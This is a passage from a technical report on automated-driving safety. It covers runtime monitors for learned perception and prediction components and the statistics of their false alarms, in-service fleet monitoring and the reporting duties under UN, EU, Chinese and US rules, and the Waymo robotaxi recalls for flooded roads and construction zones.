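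Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the method in CARLA by changing the weather during a simulated drive, but did not measure how well the confidence figure predicts detection errors. They also learned some ODD limits from simulation runs, and two of the published rules conflict. At a speed of 60 and a rain value of 1, with all other conditions identical, the car is inside its ODD under one rule and outside it under the other. The solver checks described earlier would find this mistake.

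### Detecting missed objects on the road

Yatbaz and colleagues measured how well a monitor can detect when a lidar-based object detector misses road users, using real driving recordings from nuScenes. Their monitor summarises the detector's internal activity in each frame with statistics such as averages and maxima. A small network then estimates whether the detector has missed any person or vehicle in a corridor extending 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. The 6,019 test frames included 918 with at least one miss.

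| Signal | AUROC | False-alarm rate when detecting 95% of frames with a miss |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's confidence | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| Distance to the nearest error-free training frames | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| Trained monitor, one frame | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| Trained monitor, four frames | 0.704 | 75.9% |

Confidence was worse than guessing at predicting misses, probably because misses tend to occur in crowded scenes, where at least one object usually gets a high score. A missed object may also have no score.

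The best version is still far from a usable alarm. Out of 1,000 frames, about 152 would contain a miss, and the monitor would detect 145 of them. It would also raise about 643 false alarms, so only 18% of its alarms would be correct. Yatbaz and colleagues present it as a supporting signal that needs little computation, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

### Why most alarms are false

In those recordings, 15% of frames contained a miss. If inputs beyond a component's competence are much rarer, even a far better monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is beyond the component's competence, and a monitor detects 95% of such inputs but also raises an alarm on 1% of the others. A million inputs then produce 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. The share of correct alarms is

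(0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.9%

At ten images a second, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100 would produce a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Requesting a handover each time would make the system unusable. For half the alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, the rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. More false alarms are acceptable if the car responds more mildly, such as by slowing down slightly, but one every ten seconds is still too many.

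Combining several images can make alarms much more reliable. Before any alarm, the odds that an input is beyond the component's competence are 1 to 9,999. If alarms are independent, each one multiplies those odds by 0.95 / 0.01 = 95, so three alarms in a row raise them to about 86 to 1. At ten images a second, waiting for two more images takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 95 km/h travels about 5 metres.

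But as with rain readings, errors often persist from one image to the next. The table compares independent false alarms with ones that have a 50% chance of continuing into the next image. It assumes that a truly difficult situation lasts for all three images and that the monitor has a 95% chance of detecting it in each one.

| Alarms in a row | Correct, if false alarms are independent | Correct, if half of false alarms continue |
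|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 47% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 99% | 3.3% |

The lidar results suggest that real driving is closer to the last column. Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC only from 0.686 to 0.704, and in another version of the monitor, going from four frames to eight made almost no difference. Adding data from a different sensor may therefore help more than adding another frame from the same one.

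Time helps more when the change itself persists. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, monitor a network that predicts where other vehicles will go. The car compares each prediction with what the vehicle actually did, and groups the errors into blocks. A running total W_k accumulates the evidence:

W_k = max(0, W_{k−1} + D_k − ζ)

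D_k measures how far the pattern of errors in block k departs from the normal pattern, and ζ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The monitor keeps a running total of D_k − ζ, which it never lets fall below 0, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold b. For example, let ζ be 0.05 and b be 0.20. If five blocks have D values of 0.04, 0.06, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14, the totals after each block are 0, 0.01, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.25, and the monitor raises an alarm at the fifth block. A single block of 0.14 would add only 0.09, which is not enough to raise an alarm on its own.

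Guo and Su prove that, under their assumptions, the maximum expected delay grows roughly in proportion to b, while the average time between false alarms grows at least exponentially with b. Raising b can therefore prevent many false alarms while making the delay only somewhat longer.

On nuScenes, Guo and Su's method achieved an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.69 for the better of two methods that judged each error separately. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection fell from 65% to 31%. However, they created the unusual situations by shifting recorded vehicle paths by about half a metre on average. A real change, such as snow or a new city, may produce a different pattern of errors.

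This kind of monitor could detect that drivers in city B accept shorter gaps than drivers in city A, because the prediction errors increase. The cars look the same in both cities, so a detector that examines images has no basis for raising an alarm. The monitor would not help with the first driver who pulls out, because the car can check a prediction only after the other vehicle has moved.

### Is unfamiliarity the wrong target?

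Guérin and colleagues argue that engineers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches, because its purpose is to stop wrong outputs. They simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images in 54 combinations of image datasets and networks. Even when the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because the network also misclassified familiar images. With altered images, the detector missed a larger share of errors and rejected many images that the network classified correctly.

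It is also unclear how much an input must differ from the training data to count as out-of-distribution. In one example, increasing brightness reduced a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. Someone has to decide which of these images are out-of-distribution, whereas counting errors on labelled images requires no such decision.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) makes the same criticism of research practice. Researchers say they want to detect a classifier's failures, but they test whether a method recognises outliers, regardless of whether the classifier was right. The choice of test affects which method looks best. In *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), the maximum softmax probability still outperformed newer detectors at finding errors. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) offers an explanation. The best way to catch errors on familiar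 inputs is to reject inputs near the boundary between two classes, while the best way to catch unfamiliar inputs is to reject inputs more typical of other data than of the training data. A method designed for unfamiliar inputs can therefore make error detection worse.

Li and colleagues add that engineers often need a network to cope with mild changes rather than raise an alarm. Teaching a network to be uncertain about a set of outliers reduced its accuracy on altered images by more than 10%. For a car with slightly dirty lenses, training the network on images from dirty lenses may be more useful than adding a detector that rejects those images.

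Anthony and colleagues defend detecting unfamiliar inputs on the grounds that an output can be correct by coincidence. If the image no longer contains the information needed to decide, they argue, the system should discard the output even when it happens to be right. On the road, spray might hide the whole lane while a network classifies it as empty. The output is correct if nobody is there, but the network would give the same output if somebody were. When the lane is in fact empty, a test that counts only errors would treat an alarm as false.

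This reply is persuasive for severe changes. A manufacturer's measured error rate applies to inputs like those it tested, and the manufacturer has no comparable evidence for very different ones, even if the network often handles them correctly. The landing experiment also shows the risk of relying only on a network's internal features, since the monitor that did so missed nearly all the errors under strong noise. The reply is weaker for mild changes, where rejecting every unusual image would discard many good outputs.

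The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Guérin and colleagues recommend including unfamiliar inputs when testing how well a monitor catches errors, and *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) calls for evaluating familiar and unfamiliar inputs together. For driving, such a test should also count alarms like the one in the spray separately from simple mistakes. The result would still depend on which unfamiliar inputs the engineers had collected, and Li and colleagues cite autonomous driving as a case where these inputs differ each time.

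## Observation of vehicles in service: legal duties and statistical limits

A runtime monitor checks one car at one moment, so it cannot detect a mistake in the operational profile. If the robotaxi service in city B planned for standing water on 1 trip in 1,000 but the true figure is higher, the operator can discover this only by counting how often the whole fleet encounters it.

This counting is part of in-service monitoring. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* defines in-service monitoring as data from the manufacturer and other sources that give evidence of how safely an ADS performs in the field. In-service reporting covers the data the manufacturer then passes to the authorities.

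### What a fleet records

A car with several cameras and lidars produces more data than an operator can afford to upload. Commonly, a buffer in the car holds the last half-minute or so of sensor data and constantly overwrites the oldest part. When a condition called a trigger is met, the car saves the buffer and the next few seconds. For the rest of the journey, the operator may keep only summary figures, such as distance, speed and weather.

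The thresholds in this table are invented, but the triggers are typical.

| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | A jolt of more than 10 m/s² | A light touch against a pedestrian |
| Near-miss | Less than 1.5 seconds to a collision | A pedestrian whom the software never detected |
| Fallback | A handover request or a minimal risk manoeuvre | An ODD exit that the monitor did not detect |
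| Remote-assistance request | A blocked lane that the ADS cannot get past alone | A wrong decision made with high confidence |
| Prediction error | A vehicle ends up 3 metres from every predicted position | A change in behaviour too small to reach the threshold |

The near-miss trigger uses the time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to collide if neither changed speed. For one car behind another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. A robotaxi 12 metres behind a car and closing on it at 8 m/s has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds.

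A near-miss trigger based on predicted paths works only for objects that the software has detected and whose paths it predicts correctly. In Tempe, Uber's software placed the pedestrian in the car's path only in the last 1.5 seconds before the crash. If she had cleared the lane slightly earlier, such a trigger would have saved no record of the danger.

An operator can reduce this dependence by also saving short clips at random, whatever the software detects. People, or a larger model that is too slow to run in the car, can then label the clips. If 40 of 2,000 random clips show a cyclist riding against traffic, this happens in about 2% of driving. Triggered recordings can't supply that figure, because they over-represent the moments when something went wrong.

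Requests for remote assistance need a clear definition before anyone can count them. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises documents on vehicle regulation, describes a British paper from October 2026 that sorts remote support into four categories: switching off a feature, observing the fleet, giving the ADS information while it continues to drive, and driving the vehicle. A company that counts only remote driving will report far fewer interventions than one that counts every piece of advice.

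Even with a fixed definition, a fall in requests is ambiguous. The new software may handle blocked lanes better, or it may drive on in situations where the old version correctly requested help. To find out which, engineers can run the new version on recordings of the old requests.

### Replaying recordings through new software

In a replay, engineers feed saved sensor data into a new version of the software and compare its output with what the old version did and what actually happened. If they replay the data after each change separately, they can also find out which change helped. Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash could not show this.

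Replay works well for perception, because the images do not depend on what the new version decides. It works less well for driving. If the new version brakes at 4 m/s² where the recorded car kept a steady speed, it would be 2 metres behind the recorded car after one second and 18 metres behind after three. The remaining images would no longer match the new version's view, and the other drivers would still be responding to the recorded car. Beyond the first second or two, engineers need a simulation in which other road users can react.

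A library of saved events can also be used to test every later version. But if engineers train the new version on the same events, passing the test shows little more than that the network has learned them. They should keep some events out of the training data, preferably whole days of recordings, because clips from one storm resemble one another.

### From a finding to a change

The right response to a finding depends on what the recordings show. For standing water, the operator might find any of the following.

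| Finding | Where the change belongs |
|---|---|
| The car cannot drive safely through water deeper than 10 cm | The ODD, with a depth limit that the car can check |
| The network mistakes calm water for dry road, although the sensors can tell them apart | The training and test data |
| The car copes with water but meets it more often than expected | The operational profile in the safety case |

One finding often requires several of these changes. For example, a new limit on water depth is useless if the network cannot recognise water, so the operator also needs new training data. Until the retrained network is ready, the operator can keep cars off streets that often flood. Flooded streets led to one of the Waymo recalls described in the next section.

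According to a description of AI in vehicle safety systems on GlobalAutoRegs, regulated systems do not learn in small steps while in use. Retraining the network produces a new version, which the manufacturer must validate, verify and assess again before releasing it under the UN rules on software updates.

With an end-to-end model, it can be difficult to work out which change is needed. Japan listed this among its concerns in an October 2026 paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises. Engineers have limited insight into how such a model reaches a decision and may struggle to reproduce its behaviour, and investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident. If a robotaxi drives into deep water, the engineers may not know whether the model failed to recognise the water or recognised it and drove on. They can still restrict the ODD without knowing the cause.

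### What the law requires

In June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules voted for two new texts on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), one committee adopted a UN Regulation and another established a Global Technical Regulation. The texts are separate because they fall under different treaties.

UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement and takes effect only through national law. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) represents the United States in this work. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country in the agreement should start the process of incorporating some or all of the text. A country that finds it cannot do so notifies the forum in writing and gives the reason.

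UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement by which countries recognise one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified these countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. This treaty notice is more authoritative than UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, which reported at the time of the vote that the rules would enter into force in about a month.

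Observation after approval is important in both texts. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. Vehicles must also carry a data storage system for automated driving.

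The EU regulation of 2022, already in force, covers driverless vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes between hubs, and in automated valet parking. EU law has so far limited such vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type each year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds detailed rules for valet parking, as a step towards removing the limit for vehicles with that function.

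China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on the same day as the UN notice. It applies to new types of Level 3 and Level 4 vehicle from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. The GlobalAutoRegs summary covers the standard's rules on stopping but not ODD declarations or reporting. China's representative told UNECE in January that the national rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detail, so the standard probably imposes similar duties.

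In the United States, the main federal reporting duty comes from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). For three years from April 2025, it requires named manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving ADS or Level 2 driver assistance. It does not set conditions for approving a vehicle.

| Rules | What the manufacturer declares about the ODD | What an ODD exit must trigger | What the manufacturer reports |
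|---|---|---|---|
| UN GTR No. 26 and Regulation No. 185 | The ODD of each feature, supported by a safety case | A handover to a user or a stop in a mitigated risk condition, the UN term for a minimal risk condition | Operation outside the ODD, failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, and performance problems that pose an unreasonable risk |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, as amended | The ODD and its boundary conditions, and how the design keeps the vehicle safe when conditions would exceed them | The declared control strategy, such as a lower speed, remote intervention or a minimal risk manoeuvre | Data on safety in use, to the approval authority |
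| China's GB 44721:2026 | Not covered in the summary | At Level 3, a minimal risk manoeuvre if the person does not take over; at Level 4, the manoeuvre ends in a safe area, at the roadside or in the lane | Not covered in the summary |
| US crash reporting order | Nothing in advance, but each crash report has a field for whether the vehicle was inside its ODD | Nothing | Crashes above set thresholds |

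The Chinese rules describe the stop in the most detail. A Level 3 vehicle must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre and should try to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes a roadside stop unsafe. The vehicle must switch on its hazard lights and let the person intervene. The person can reactivate the system only after restarting the powertrain.

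In April 2026, SAE International proposed guidance under which features with and without a fallback user must both aim to stop in a safe place after an ODD exit. But in another proposal to UNECE that month, it pointed out that the UN duty to report a failed stop does not cover a vehicle that reaches a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, or conflicts with other traffic during the manoeuvre. If a robotaxi leaves its ODD in fog and stops just beyond a bend, the stop could therefore count as a success unless something else about the event requires a report.

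It is also unclear how long the recording should continue. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a British paper for the October meeting that offers three possible ways to record what happens after certain features leave their ODD. This matters because, in the seconds after an exit, a vehicle drives under conditions that its manufacturer may never have tested.

The EU's new rules for valet parking cover false exits from the ODD. For example, a brief position error of a few metres may make a parking car appear to be outside the garage. If the car then confirms that it is still inside its ODD, it may continue at once without entering a minimal risk condition. This is sensible, but two manufacturers can therefore report very different numbers of exits from the same driving, depending on how long each waits for confirmation. The rules also require the operating manual to include a process for assessing planned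 changes to the ODD.

### When is a problem serious enough to report?

Under the draft UN guidance, manufacturers would have to judge which performance problems inside the declared ODD pose an unreasonable risk. In May 2026, SAE International proposed that they judge this by analysing how often a problem occurs and how severe it is. Another proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would count limitations that go beyond expected variability or acceptable degradation, and would remove references to exceeding overall thresholds for exposure to hazards.

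Frequency is a reasonable criterion for reporting common, mild problems, such as braking a little too hard for shadows, but a poor one for rare, severe problems. If a fleet has driven a million kilometres and its cars have failed to notice a child once, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 failures per million kilometres, a more than 200-fold range. The manufacturer could estimate the rate reliably only after more such failures, so the first severe event should be enough to require a report.

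The EU regulation defines an unreasonable risk as one that is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. Applying this definition requires knowing how often human drivers crash in the same conditions. A robotaxi that drives mostly at night in the rain would look less safe than it is if it were compared with the average for all human driving.

The steps after a report are less strictly defined. The European Commission proposed guidance wording that links monitoring and reporting to analysis, system updates and continuous improvement. According to UNECE, the proposal also removed the word "expected" so that the explanation would not seem to create an obligation.

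### More standing water than expected

An operator can test its operational profile by comparing the number of events it expected with the number it recorded. In city B, it expected 10 trips in 10,000 to meet standing water, but 26 did. If trips meet water independently of one another, the number of such trips follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. With an expected count of 10, the chance of 26 or more is

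P(X ≥ 26) = Σ e⁻¹⁰ · 10ᵏ / k!, summed over k = 26, 27, 28 and so on, ≈ 0.000018

Chance would therefore produce such a count about twice in 100,000 tries. If the assumption of independence holds, the operational profile was almost certainly wrong. The 95% interval for the true rate is 17 to 38 trips in 10,000, so standing water is probably between 1.7 and 3.8 times as common as the operator assumed.

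Floods are not independent, though, because one storm affects many trips. Suppose every storm floods the routes of exactly five trips. The operator then expected two storms, and at least six must have occurred to affect 26 trips. The chance of six or more storms is about 1.7%, nearly a thousand times higher than the chance calculated for independent floods. The count is still a reason to review the profile, but the month could also have been unusually wet. The operator should count storms as well as trips, and compare the month with several years of local weather records.

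A software update that makes the cars better at recognising water can also raise the count, even if the streets are no wetter. Replaying older recordings through the new detector would show how much of the increase comes from the update.

A large fleet raises a further problem, because its operator will test many conditions at once. Checking 200 conditions every week means running 10,400 tests a year. If the operator investigates every result that has a probability of 1% or less of arising by chance, it will have about 104 false alarms a year. Lowering that threshold to 2 in 100,000 reduces false alarms to about one every five years, but the operator will also miss smaller changes.

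Small changes take more data to detect. If 13 trips meet water when the operator expected 10, the increase could easily be due to chance, which would produce 13 or more about 21% of the time. With ten times as many trips, the same proportional increase would be 130 instead of 100, and chance would produce 130 or more only about 0.2% of the time. Regular reports on a whole fleet are therefore useful even when no single event stands out. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Safety Monitoring Framework*, a British proposal, includes periodic reports to the regulator that would establish trends.

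The operator can then put the new frequency into the safety case. Suppose tests showed one serious error for every 500 trips through standing water. On average, 10,000 trips of all kinds would produce 0.02 such errors at the old frequency and 0.052 at the new one. The new error rate is acceptable if it is within the limit in the safety case, which the operator should have set before seeing the count.

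### A million kilometres without a failure

Suppose a fleet drives a million kilometres and records no serious failure. If failures occur independently at a rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in n kilometres is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3 / n

For a million kilometres, the bound is about three failures per million kilometres. The true rate may be far lower, but the record does not rule out a rate just below three.

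By the same formula, a fleet would have to drive 300 million kilometres without a failure to support the stronger claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one failure per 100 million kilometres. A thousand robotaxis that each cover 200 km a day would need about four years. If the operator released new software every month, it would have used nearly 50 versions by then and would have to justify treating them as one system.

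The bound is much weaker for any particular condition. If 0.1% of the million kilometres involved standing water, the fleet drove 1,000 kilometres in it. With no failures, the upper bound there is three failures per 1,000 kilometres, or 3,000 per million. A manufacturer could therefore have an excellent overall record and know almost nothing about how the function performs in a condition that its ODD permits.

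Moving to another city raises the same difficulty. If standing water is 2.6 times as common there, the overall bound from the old city no longer applies, because vehicles will more often encounter a condition for which the old record provides little evidence.

In-service data can quickly show whether a system fails often. A million kilometres without a failure would be strong evidence against a rate of ten failures per million kilometres, because at that rate the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 22,000. Proving that failures are very rare takes much longer, so the safety case also needs evidence from tests and from the design.

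### Indicators that do not wait for a crash

Serious crashes are too rare to guide an operator from week to week. Safety performance indicators measure whether a system remains safe in operation. Lagging indicators count outcomes such as crashes and injuries, while leading indicators count events that may precede them, such as near-misses and risky behaviour. An ODD can have its own leading indicators, such as the number of late handover requests per 1,000 km.

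A leading indicator is useful only if it is related to crashes. The European Commission presented a test of this in October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The researchers used SHRP2, a collection of recordings from human drivers, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, to measure how well several indicators distinguished crashes from normal driving.

| Indicator | What it measures | Area under the curve |
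|---|---|---|
| Distance headway | The distance to the vehicle ahead | 0.883 |
| Time to collision | The gap divided by the closing speed | 0.832 |

The area under the curve (AUROC) for headway means that a random crash scores as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time. Headway may have done better than time to collision because time to collision misses some risky situations. If one car follows another at a distance of 10 metres and both travel at 25 m/s, the closing speed is zero and time to collision is undefined. But if the car in front stopped instantly, the following car would have only 0.4 seconds before hitting it.

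Both results are good for such simple measurements, but crashes are so rare that nearly all individual alarms would be false, as with the monitors of learned components. The indicators are more useful for comparing months or software versions, because a rise in alarms across thousands of trips can be informative.

The larger limitation is that the data come from human drivers. People often follow too closely when they are impatient or distracted, so a short headway may indicate how they drive. An ADS can hold exactly the distance its engineers chose and still fail to detect a stopped lorry. If it calculates the indicator from its own detections, the missed lorry will not affect the result. A manufacturer would need to test the same indicators against crashes and near-misses of automated vehicles, using distances measured independently of the driving software. The European Commission plans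 to extend the work to other datasets and collect data in the field.

Counting near-misses also saves only a limited amount of time. SHRP2 contains nearly four near-crashes for every crash. If the ratio were the same in an automated fleet, an operator counting both would record events almost five times as fast as one counting crashes alone. The 300 million kilometres in the earlier calculation would fall to about 63 million, but the operator would be measuring a mixture of crashes and near-misses instead of serious failures.

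Another approach is to measure the quality of driving. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a method in which expert assessors record their opinions of how well a person drives, and formulas called assertions express the relationships between road users. These formulas could show that a robotaxi habitually merges too late, even if nobody has had to brake. However, setting numerical criteria for Europe's many scenarios and driving cultures would require a much larger version of the study.

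### Which crashes reach the regulator

The reporting rules in the US order affect how safe vehicles appear in its data. A company must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or any vehicle in the crash hits a vulnerable road user. It must also do so if a vehicle needs towing, but only when the crash involves an ADS. Only for ADS vehicles, the company must also file a monthly report on less serious crashes with property damage likely to exceed $1,000. It must report crashes with less damage only if the ADS vehicle was the only one in the crash or struck another vehicle or object.

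These differences make a simple comparison between ADS and Level 2 systems misleading. Suppose each type of car has 20 crashes that only damage property, with more than $1,000 of damage each time. The ADS operator must report all 20, while the maker of the Level 2 cars must report only those in which an airbag deploys. The ADS would look more dangerous only because the rules require more of its crashes to be reported.

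Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they learn about. The duty to report a crash begins when a company has notice of it, which can come from the vehicle, a customer, a lawsuit or the press. A robotaxi operator owns its cars and will usually find a dented door the same day, while a manufacturer of privately owned cars may never hear about one. An operator with good monitoring can therefore report more crashes than one with poor monitoring and the same safety record.

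The order counts an ADS as engaged if it was active at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash (about 790 metres at 95 km/h). A crash is therefore still counted if the system hands over at the last moment. But a driver might take over at the car's request as it enters fog, then crash 40 seconds later because they never regained a full view of the traffic. That crash would fall outside the window, although the ODD exit may have contributed to it.

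NHTSA's order requires companies to report crashes but not the distance each fleet drives, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Companies may also ask NHTSA to treat their answer on whether the vehicle was inside its ODD as confidential business information. If NHTSA agrees, it can still use the answer, but outside researchers cannot count how many crashes happened inside and outside the declared limits.

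The details of an ODD might help a competitor, which is a reason to keep them confidential, but that reason is much weaker for a yes-or-no answer about a single crash. NHTSA tells companies to keep confidentiality requests narrow, and publishing this field by default seems better.

The order could also change or lapse. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* requests another three years of approval for collecting the reports, with modifications. The 2025 version already revised some earlier requirements, so anyone who studies trends over several years has to check whether the number of crashes changed or only the definition of a reportable crash.

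### What a fleet never records

A fleet has no recordings from conditions that it avoids. If the operator in city B suspends service in the heaviest storms, the 26 trips include only floods that occurred while the cars were running. That count is right for assessing the current service, but it would be much too low for deciding whether to run in those storms, because the missing trips are the ones most likely to encounter deep water.

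Cars also drive through conditions without recognising them. An operator can estimate how many cases it missed by comparing two independent sources. Suppose the cars' triggers identified standing water on 26 trips, a later check against the city drainage department's reports identified 20, and 13 trips appear in both lists. The triggers found 13 of the department's 20 trips, or 65%. If they found the same share of all trips with standing water, the total is 26 / 0.65 = 40, and the triggers missed 14. If both sources tend to miss shallow water on side streets, the true total would be higher than 40.

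A vehicle's recording does not capture every effect of its driving. For example, a robotaxi may brake sharply and drive on while two cars behind it collide. The US order covers such a crash if the robotaxi contributed to it or someone alleges that it did, but the operator can report the crash only if it learns of it. Other effects involve no event to record. A wheelchair user may avoid a street because the robotaxis there stop too close to the kerb ramp.

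Recordings are also poor evidence of why people act as they do. They can show that a driver in city B pulled out into a 3-second gap, but not whether that driver always accepts such gaps or expected the robotaxi to give way. If drivers have learned that robotaxis always brake, the fleet has changed the behaviour it records. The operator can check this by measuring the gaps drivers accept in front of ordinary cars on the same streets, for example with a fixed roadside camera.

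## Flooded roads, construction zones and school buses: the Waymo recalls

Between December 2025 and June 2026, Waymo decided on three recalls of its robotaxis for mistakes that bear on what an ODD should contain. None required a trip to a garage, because Waymo owns the cars and can change their software and limits remotely. But a manufacturer must still describe the defect and the remedy to NHTSA, so the filings describe in unusual detail how a large driverless fleet fails.

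| Subject | Date of decision | Vehicles | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 2 December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped or slowed for a bus, then drove on too early |
| Flooded roads | 24 April 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for standing water on faster roads, then drove in |
| Construction zones | 8 June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving at speed |

### What Waymo had declared

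California requires a manufacturer to identify its ODD when it applies for a permit to deploy driverless cars. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must also approve some later changes in advance, such as a larger service area (Huneycutt, 2026, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*).

The ODD in Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) includes freeways, city streets and rural roads, all speed limits, all hours, and "all rain, fog, and other conditions". The only weather it excludes is widespread snow or ice on the road. The statement does not mention floods, construction zones or school buses. This is close to a permissive ODD, and on a literal reading it includes flooded streets.

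Waymo also sets narrower limits, called operating parameters, which it can change at any time. It may restrict driving at certain hours, near certain road features or in certain weather, and a car that encounters conditions outside these limits should reach a minimal risk condition. The approved ODD can therefore stay the same for months while the operating parameters change with the weather. This is practical for the operator, but the statement does not list the current parameters, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether a car was within them.

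### Flooded roads

In December 2025, well before the recall, Waymo paused its San Francisco service because of a flash flood warning, as reported in KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and continued at reduced speed. The flood swept it into a creek (Ferrell, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters*).

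The car had the information it needed but responded wrongly. It is less clear whether the water was outside its ODD. California's ODD statement does not apply in Texas, and Waymo has not published the operating parameters in force that day. After the event, the company excluded "additional operating conditions", which suggests it already excluded some flood risks but not this one. The filing also does not explain why the car failed to stop. The defect concerns only faster roads, so the software may have been designed to avoid stopping in fast traffic, but Waymo has not confirmed this.

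Waymo restricted the whole fleet on the day of the accident, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars from driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. Its filing describes this as a change to the "approved scope of operation", though some news reports called it a software fix. The interim remedy therefore narrowed the conditions in which the cars could drive, without changing what a car would do on reaching deep water.

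This remedy works only if someone expects the flood. Waymo said the flooding in Atlanta in May began before the official flash flood advisory (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, was in a robotaxi that got stuck three times on one journey. It first tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park, where a customer service agent had to reverse it. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it chose the lane with more water and got stuck again.

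If Knudsen is right about the speed, the car may not have detected the second flood, unlike the car in San Antonio. The car park incident shows that a car whose fallback is to pull over has to check that the stopping place is free of the hazard it is escaping. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about floods that weather forecasts would not help with, such as those from a burst water main.

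Waymo also paused service that month in Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. One car in Austin made the opposite mistake, stalling because of water on the road while human drivers in the next lane passed through without difficulty, Traffic Technology Today reports. Making the cars more cautious about water would cause more needless stops like this one.

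On 18 November a storm dropped 58.7 mm of rain on central San Francisco, almost the city's average of 66 mm for the whole month. According to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026), Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced its fleet, but did not suspend the service until after 11 a.m. At least five cars got stuck on flooded streets. One passenger waited half an hour before Waymo's staff moved the car remotely.

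Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes some of the cars blocking intersections and one stopping in the middle of a flooded crosswalk. Stopping is better than driving into a creek, but a car stopped in an intersection can delay an ambulance. The reports do not establish whether the cars stopped because they detected the water or because it disabled them. If they detected it, the remaining problem was where they stopped.

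Waymo suspended the service before the next storms, from 4 a.m. on 23 November. Its reasons included the forecast, exceptionally high tides and a wish to keep roads clear for emergency crews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The pause therefore doesn't prove that Waymo thought its cars couldn't cope. Pausing service is the most reliable way to respect a limit that the cars cannot yet check well, but it also cancels many trips that would have been safe.

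It is unclear whether Waymo has completed a permanent remedy. On 11 May, NHTSA told Waymo in a letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that the company had not supplied one and must file an amended report. In late November, the Los Angeles Times still described the response as tighter weather limits plus software safeguards that Waymo had said it was working on. Waymo may have improved the software in the meantime, but the events in San Francisco give reason to doubt that the problem is solved.

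### Construction zones

Waymo's California ODD includes freeway driving, and driving past roadworks in an open lane is an ordinary part of that. Ordinary drivers may not use a closed lane, so the car has to recognise the closure and stay out. Entering a closed lane is therefore a failure inside the ODD rather than an undetected exit from it.

Waymo lists 13 such events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to improve how the cars learned of and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

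In Phoenix, the cars failed to detect the closure. Waymo says that in the Bay Area the system gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The difference matters because a runtime monitor that shares the car's perception system can raise an alarm only about cones the system has recognised. Waymo has not published which explanation applies to which car.

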